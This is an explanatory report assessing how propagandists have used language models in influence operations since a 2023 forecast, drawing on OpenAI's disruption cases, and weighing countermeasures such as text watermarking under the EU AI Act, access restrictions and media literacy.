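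The clearest evidence for larger campaigns is the rise in DC Weekly's output after it adopted AI, which the Clemson researchers described in *Generative propaganda*. That study compares one site with its own past, so other changes at the same time could explain part of the increase. Publishing more also does not guarantee more readers. In 2025, OpenAI revisited an operation it called Stop News, whose videos featured an AI newsreader. The main X account of its "Newstop Africa" brand had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets.

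Two campaigns from China that OpenAI described in June 2026 used ChatGPT for much of what Goldstein and colleagues had expected. In one, the operators wrote prompts in Chinese asking for English comments in which supposed Americans blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and for code to automate logging in to social media accounts. In one of their work reports, they proposed repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences on Facebook, which is similar to the testing that Goldstein and colleagues thought would become cheaper. In the other campaign, the operators asked for batches of short comments and cartoons criticising American tariffs, and for text in Italian and Japanese as well as English. Neither campaign gained much genuine engagement, and OpenAI put the second in Category 1.

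Firms for hire appear repeatedly in OpenAI's cases. OpenAI thought the people behind the data centre campaign probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. In OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025), accounts probably based in China generated Spanish articles that Latin American news sites published, some under the name of a person they linked to a Chinese company. But Goldstein and colleagues had pointed out that political actors were already turning to such firms for reasons unrelated to AI, so these cases do not show that language models caused the shift. They also do not show that the number of propagandists has grown, because there is no comparable count from before OpenAI started looking.

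The prediction about new tactics has the least support. The operations described here did not rely on chatbots that argued with targets one to one, although experiments have since shown that models can persuade people in conversation. The nearest thing to a plan for personalised propaganda appears in internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, which researchers at Vanderbilt University publicised in 2025. The documents describe a system for collecting people's social media data, profiling them and generating messages to suit. They are good evidence of what the company hoped to build, but weak evidence of how well it worked. The data centre campaign included one tactic that OpenAI considered new, but it was much simpler. The operators posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and wrote to a YouTuber to encourage the airing of a former Chinese police officer's criticism of America.

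### Discovery, and the operations nobody has found

Goldstein and colleagues expected varied wording to make propaganda harder to find. Besides avoiding spam filters, propagandists can use a model to repeat a claim in different words. This is useful to them because, as *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains, people are more inclined to believe a claim they have encountered before.

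But accounts that post different text can still be linked by their behavior. OpenAI connected the tariff campaign to other fake accounts partly because accounts from both groups had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. Those accounts were all created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. Using ChatGPT also gave operators a new way to get caught, because it exposed their prompts, and sometimes their plans, to an American company that was looking for them.

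This makes OpenAI's cases a skewed sample, because they include only operators who used its service and whom it detected. A group that ran an open-weight model on its own computers, wrote well and managed its accounts carefully would be missing. The low ratings may mean that most such operations fail, or that the clumsy ones are easier to find. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish and rates them itself.

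### Hired people and invented journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two operations that had spread much further. OpenAI rated the one from Russia Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, and the one from Iran Category 4 (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026; CyberScoop, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, 2026).

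The Russian operators ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented manager called Mia Clark. They paid local researchers who apparently did not know their employers were Russian. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. The IRA had used a similar method, hiring unwitting freelancers through a front, and Goldstein and colleagues had expected language models to make this unnecessary.

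The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to create some propaganda, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, a few of which drew fact-checks and official denials. For the think tank, though, hired researchers offered things that a model writing from Russia could not. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the staff interviewed experts, and real people working in good faith are also more convincing to anyone who checks who they are. By contrast, another Russian-linked front that OpenAI had exposed in August, the International Burke Institute, published copied research under the names of people who had not written it, even though language models had made new text easy to produce.

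NPR attributes the Category 5 rating to a politician's public response. The quality of the machine-written prose had little to do with the rating. By their own account, the operators posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report on it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against believing their claims of success.

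The Iranian operation fits the 2023 expectations much better. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long English articles and write pitches to editors, and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson, told NPR that a few years earlier an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. The operation is the best real example of the change in content that Goldstein and colleagues expected, in which a model makes up for a propagandist's weak command of the target's language.

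### Is text the bottleneck?

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that false stories were already plentiful, that most people saw few of them, and that the people who consumed a lot were mostly looking for them. If demand and reach limit the effect of misinformation, a larger supply of text should change little, and better text may not change much more.

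Goldstein and colleagues had cited evidence for this view. In one study of the 2016 US election, 1 per cent of Twitter users accounted for 80 per cent of exposure to fake news. In another, Twitter users who had interacted with IRA accounts showed no substantial change in political attitudes. Goldstein and colleagues also acknowledged that if most operations rely on a flood of short posts, propagandists may gain little from models that can write longer text.

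In the Iranian case, the same operators used the same tool to generate both articles and batches of social media comments. The comments attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI put them in Category 2 and the articles in Category 4. Bot Mutiny reports that, across the 30 operations OpenAI had exposed by then, those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. The outlets supplied the audience, as we would expect from Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument.

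But the operators had to get into those outlets, and good English helped. An editor who would reject a clumsy article may accept a fluent one, so better text can sometimes reach more readers. It is hard to say how often that happened. At least one of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site whose staff do not review community posts before publication. The Inside Syria Media Center had placed articles by invented journalists years earlier without a language model.

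The objection is weakest where someone has a duty to read what arrives, as officials do in a public consultation. A person who floods one with comments, as the student in Idaho could have done, doesn't need followers, and officials may take the number of comments as a sign of public opinion. This kind of fraud predates language models. In 2017, false and repeated comments made up much of the response to an American consultation on internet regulation. The repetition helped researchers spot them, but a language model would let the sender word each comment differently.

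## Where did the 2023 report say operations could be stopped, and what has been tried?

Goldstein and colleagues thought defenders could step in at several places, including public consultations. They applied the military term "kill chain", meaning the steps an attack must complete to succeed, to influence operations that use language models. The propagandist needs a model that can write realistic text, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that the text can sway. Blocking any one of these stops the operation, or at least its use of AI.

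| What the propagandist needs | Measures that might prevent it |
|---|---|
| A capable model | Developers make output easier to detect |
| | Developers make models keep closer to the facts |
| | Developers or others plant specially marked data online, so that models trained on it give themselves away |
| | Governments restrict the collection of training data |
| | Governments control AI chips |
| Access to the model | AI companies restrict who can use their models and how |
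| | AI companies agree norms on what to release |
| | AI companies improve security against theft and tampering |
| A way to distribute the text | Platforms and AI companies work together to identify it |
| | Platforms demand proof that a user is a person |
| | Bodies that invite public comments protect themselves against fake ones |
| | Software and websites record where content came from |
| An audience it can sway | Institutions teach media literacy |
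| | Developers build AI tools that help readers judge what they see |

Goldstein and colleagues applied four tests to each measure. Technical feasibility is whether anyone can build it. Social feasibility is whether law, politics and commercial incentives allow it, and whether one organisation can act alone or needs its rivals to cooperate. Downside risk covers harms such as censorship and bias, and impact is how far the measure would reduce the threat if it worked. Removing all machine-written text from the internet, for example, would have an enormous impact but is not technically feasible. Warning people about such text is something anyone can do, though it would achieve much less.

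None of the 14 measures passed all four tests. Goldstein and colleagues endorsed none of them, but thought a combination might make an important difference. They also noted that propagandists can succeed without AI, so measures aimed at language models can only add to existing defences.

### Why a short post is hard to mark

OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 had already performed poorly on short texts, and Goldstein and colleagues expected detection to become harder as models improved. One answer was to build models whose output carries a hidden statistical pattern. Researchers at Meta had done something similar with images, but text has less room for a hidden signal because readers can see every changed word, whereas a pixel can be altered without anyone noticing.

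A common way to mark text is to add a watermark as the model writes. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In January 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland published a design in which the software uses each token to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, then nudges the model to pick its next token from the green half. Anyone who knows the rule can repeat the splits and count the green tokens. Watermarked text should have more of them than ordinary text, where about half the tokens are green.

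Suppose the nudge raises the green share to 70 per cent. A 200-token passage then contains about 140 green tokens. If each token in ordinary text independently has a 50 per cent chance of being green, fewer than one ordinary passage in 100 million will contain that many. A 50-token post contains about 35 green tokens with the nudge, and roughly one ordinary post in 300 will contain at least 35 by chance. A platform that used this threshold on a million 50-token posts written by people would wrongly flag about 3,300 of them.

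Nudging the model's word choices more strongly would make the pattern clearer, but it would also lead the model to choose worse words. *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), which presents the first draft of a European Union code on marking AI content, lists very short texts among the hard cases because marking them would reduce their quality.

The final code, published in June 2026, helps companies comply with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signing the code is voluntary, but the marking requirement is binding. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026),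 free-form text needs a watermark under the code only if it is longer than 200 tokens. That is roughly 150 English words, so most social media posts don't need one.

PPC Land (2026) reports that the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens because current techniques can mark a text of that length with at least basic reliability, and that they expect the threshold to fall. Because text watermarks are less reliable than those in other media, companies may limit the detection tool to verified experts such as fact-checkers and independent researchers.

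Anthropic signed the code and began marking Claude's output worldwide in August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. Bonk (2026), in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, reports a narrower plan from OpenAI that will cover text and code generated in the EU. This seems to leave out a foreign operator who generates text elsewhere for European readers. Southern (2026), in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*, points out that failing to find a watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The writer may have used another model or reworded the output.

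The AI Act also requires publishers to label some AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to PPC Land, the review must include fact-checking, and a company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A newspaper may comply, but a covert operator is already hiding who wrote the text and has little reason to label it. Labels may also make readers trust honest publishers less. Goldstein and colleagues cited a study of Airbnb hosts in which people who knew that AI had written some of the profiles put less trust in those they suspected.

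### Facts, planted data and chips

Making models more truthful might reduce blatant falsehoods, but Goldstein and colleagues warned that it could also help propagandists, who often build on something true. They thought output that stayed close to the truth might be more persuasive than output that was often false. Hackenburg's later finding that facts and evidence persuaded people best partly supports this, although many of those facts were unreliable.

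Planting marked data across the internet would need no agreement among developers, because their software would collect it along with everything else. But it would mean secretly filling the web with altered text. Developers might also filter out the marked data, and nobody knew whether the method would work for text. Governments could pass limits on data collection, but developers in other countries could ignore them.

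In October 2022, the United States began restricting exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment and software used to make and design them. Goldstein and colleagues thought this could slow the development of Chinese language models. They also called it a blunt instrument that would affect many other industries, and noted that governments, often the most effective propagandists, were the most likely to find a way around it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the leading open-weight model in December 2026 was Chinese. The controls may have slowed China's developers, but its propagandists still have access to capable models.

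### Restricting access when another model is free

A company that runs a model on its own servers can control who uses it and how. It can admit only trusted institutions, or ask customers to state their purpose and cut off those who depart from it. It can also limit how much each user generates, refuse certain requests, or forbid apps that let strangers send the model any text. OpenAI once made customers' stated purpose a core part of its checks on GPT-3 users, but by late 2021 it had switched to a faster, automated sign-up.

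Commercial pressure of this kind creates what Goldstein and colleagues called a collective action problem. A company that restricts access needs staff to check customers, and the checks drive some customers away. If a competitor offers an equally good model and asks fewer questions, propagandists can go there, and the careful company has lost business without protecting anyone. A common standard or a law could bind all the companies, and three of them, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21, had published joint guidelines in 2022. But even a perfect agreement among companies that sell access fails if someone else publishes an equally good model for download, because nobody can monitor the copies or take them back. In *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, a summary of their report, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues expected propagandists to turn to downloadable models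 if developers restricted the best ones.

Raschka measured how far open-weight models, the free alternative, lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a set of benchmarks and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Companies may have better models that they have not released, so the lag behind their best models could be longer.

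These measures concern general ability, but writing propaganda does not require much of it. GPT-3's articles were already nearly as persuasive as real propaganda in 2021, so a propagandist can manage with a model that is three months behind, or even three years. Restrictions can still raise costs, as Musser argued in 2023. Suppose a person spends 20 cents' worth of time reviewing each post, and can use half of the posts from a restricted model but only 40 per cent of those from a free one. Ignoring the cost of generating them, a usable post costs 40 cents with the restricted model and 50 cents with the free one. That difference shrinks as free models improve.

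Operators were still using ChatGPT in 2026, when they could have downloaded a capable model, and this gave OpenAI a chance to catch them. They probably stayed with ChatGPT more for its convenience than because it was better than the models they could download.

Goldstein and colleagues acknowledged that restricting access also concentrates power in a few companies. They disclosed that several of them worked for AI developers, which matters most here because OpenAI sells access to its models and would gain if free ones became scarcer. Open models also serve people whom the companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with no commercial market. Mozilla adds that Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

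A company can instead give almost everyone access and look for abuse afterwards. Ordinary users lose little this way, although the company still decides what counts as abuse. The other two measures at this stage, release norms and better security, protect only models that are not yet public.

### What AI companies can find, and what they miss

Goldstein and colleagues suggested that AI companies could keep records of their models' output. A platform that suspected a group of accounts would send their posts to the company, which would search its records for the user who had generated them. The company could then look for that user's other text elsewhere and perhaps expose accounts that nobody had suspected. Searching for exact copies would fail if the operator changed a word. Searching for near-copies would produce more errors, so it would work better on a large batch of posts than on one.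 The scheme would not cover encrypted services such as WhatsApp or any platform that refused to take part. According to Freshfields, the first draft of the EU's code required internal logging "where necessary", but the final version makes it optional.

In practice the search often starts with the AI company. OpenAI looks for users whose activity suggests a covert campaign, bans them and publishes what it found. It has issued such reports for two and a half years, and in the first one on influence operations it said it had shared technical leads with other companies. NPR reports that OpenAI used the Russian operators' reports to their superiors as leads and investigated the impact of the campaigns they mentioned. OpenAI also passed information on the Russian and Iranian cases to the authorities, according to Bot Mutiny.

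The Russian case also shows the limits of a ban. The operators lost access to ChatGPT, but the think tank relied largely on hired researchers, and the ban could not by itself remove them, the website or the articles. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the operators had already disguised their location. They might do so again to open new accounts, or download a model instead.

AI companies see prompts and platforms see accounts, so someone has to combine the two kinds of evidence. CSET had advised defenders to concentrate on fake accounts, and outside researchers and government units did much of that work. Many of them have since lost staff, funding or access to data.

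### The loss of outside investigators

The Stanford Internet Observatory, which helped produce the 2023 report, was among the first to shrink. It had studied false claims about American elections, and Republican members of Congress and private litigants accused it of helping the government censor people. Its founding director, Alex Stamos, stepped down in late 2023. In 2024 Stanford did not renew the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta, who co-wrote the report. The observatory stopped its research on elections. Stanford said that work on child safety and other subjects would continue, and denied that it had dismantled the observatory because of outside pressure.

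Researchers also lost much of their access to platform data. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to follow how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement is open only to academics and non-profit researchers who apply, which excludes most newsrooms. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

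The US government closed or cut several units that worked on foreign influence. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, shut in December 2024 after Congress failed to extend its mandate, and in April 2025 the department closed the office that had replaced it. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she would fold the main functions of the Foreign Malign Influence Center into other parts of her office. The Trump administration argued that such units had policed Americans' speech or duplicated other work.

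In 2023 Goldstein and colleagues called the American response "fractured" and asked for closer cooperation between government, companies and academics. By late 2025 some of the organizations that might have cooperated no longer existed. AI companies' own reports have probably become more important as a result, and fewer outsiders can check them.

### Checking people, files and public comments

Platforms could ask users to prove that they are human with a puzzle, a live video or another biometric test. This would disrupt accounts that post a model's text automatically. It would do little against an organisation like the IRA, which can hire people to pass the test, and an account that has passed may look more trustworthy. The main objection is that identity checks threaten anonymity, which many people need for legitimate reasons. A platform could reduce this harm by testing only accounts that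 post unusually often, but a patient operator would post less to avoid the test.

Provenance standards record where a file came from and who has edited it, and protect the record with a cryptographic signature. C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies, has developed one. It works much better for photographs than for text, because anyone can copy words out of a file and leave the record behind. Goldstein and colleagues thought that tracking text this way might require changes to the basic protocols of the web. Under the EU's code, a watermark alone is enough for free-form text, because such text can't carry the record with it. A record that names the author also threatens anonymity, but it could instead show only whether a machine produced the content.

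Bodies that invite public comments could check who sends them. Goldstein and colleagues cited a US audit that contacted people whose names appeared on comments. At some agencies, as many as 30 per cent of those contacted said they had not written the comment filed under their name. Stricter checks would catch some of this fraud but also discourage people from commenting. The body that advises US agencies on procedure had preferred not to propose sweeping changes, partly because AI might help more people take part.

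### What to teach readers

The measures so far try to reduce the supply of propaganda, but people would still want stories that suit their views. Goldstein and colleagues therefore considered AI tools that could find better sources or point out flaws in an argument. Such tools might have their own biases, and readers might choose the ones that agreed with them.

The 2023 report also discussed media literacy campaigns, which had some evidence behind them and could be run by a school or charity without anyone else's agreement. But existing lessons often taught people to spot fake accounts by their repetitive posts or lack of personal detail, and a language model can avoid both. Goldstein and colleagues thought it more useful to teach people to check claims and recognise slanted writing, because these skills work whoever wrote the text. The skills would help less against an operation meant only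 to distract people from real news.

A warning that any account might be a bot also gives people an excuse to dismiss whoever disagrees with them. Propagandists often want that general distrust. In CyberScoop's *Researchers*, published when the report came out, Goldstein cautioned against "threat inflation" and said using a language model would not automatically give an operation a big effect.

Later evidence supports the worry about distrust. In experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, which Emma Hoes and colleagues published in 2024, media literacy tips made people less likely to believe true claims as well as false ones. This doesn't rule out such lessons, but tests of them should measure both whether people reject false stories and whether they still believe accurate news.
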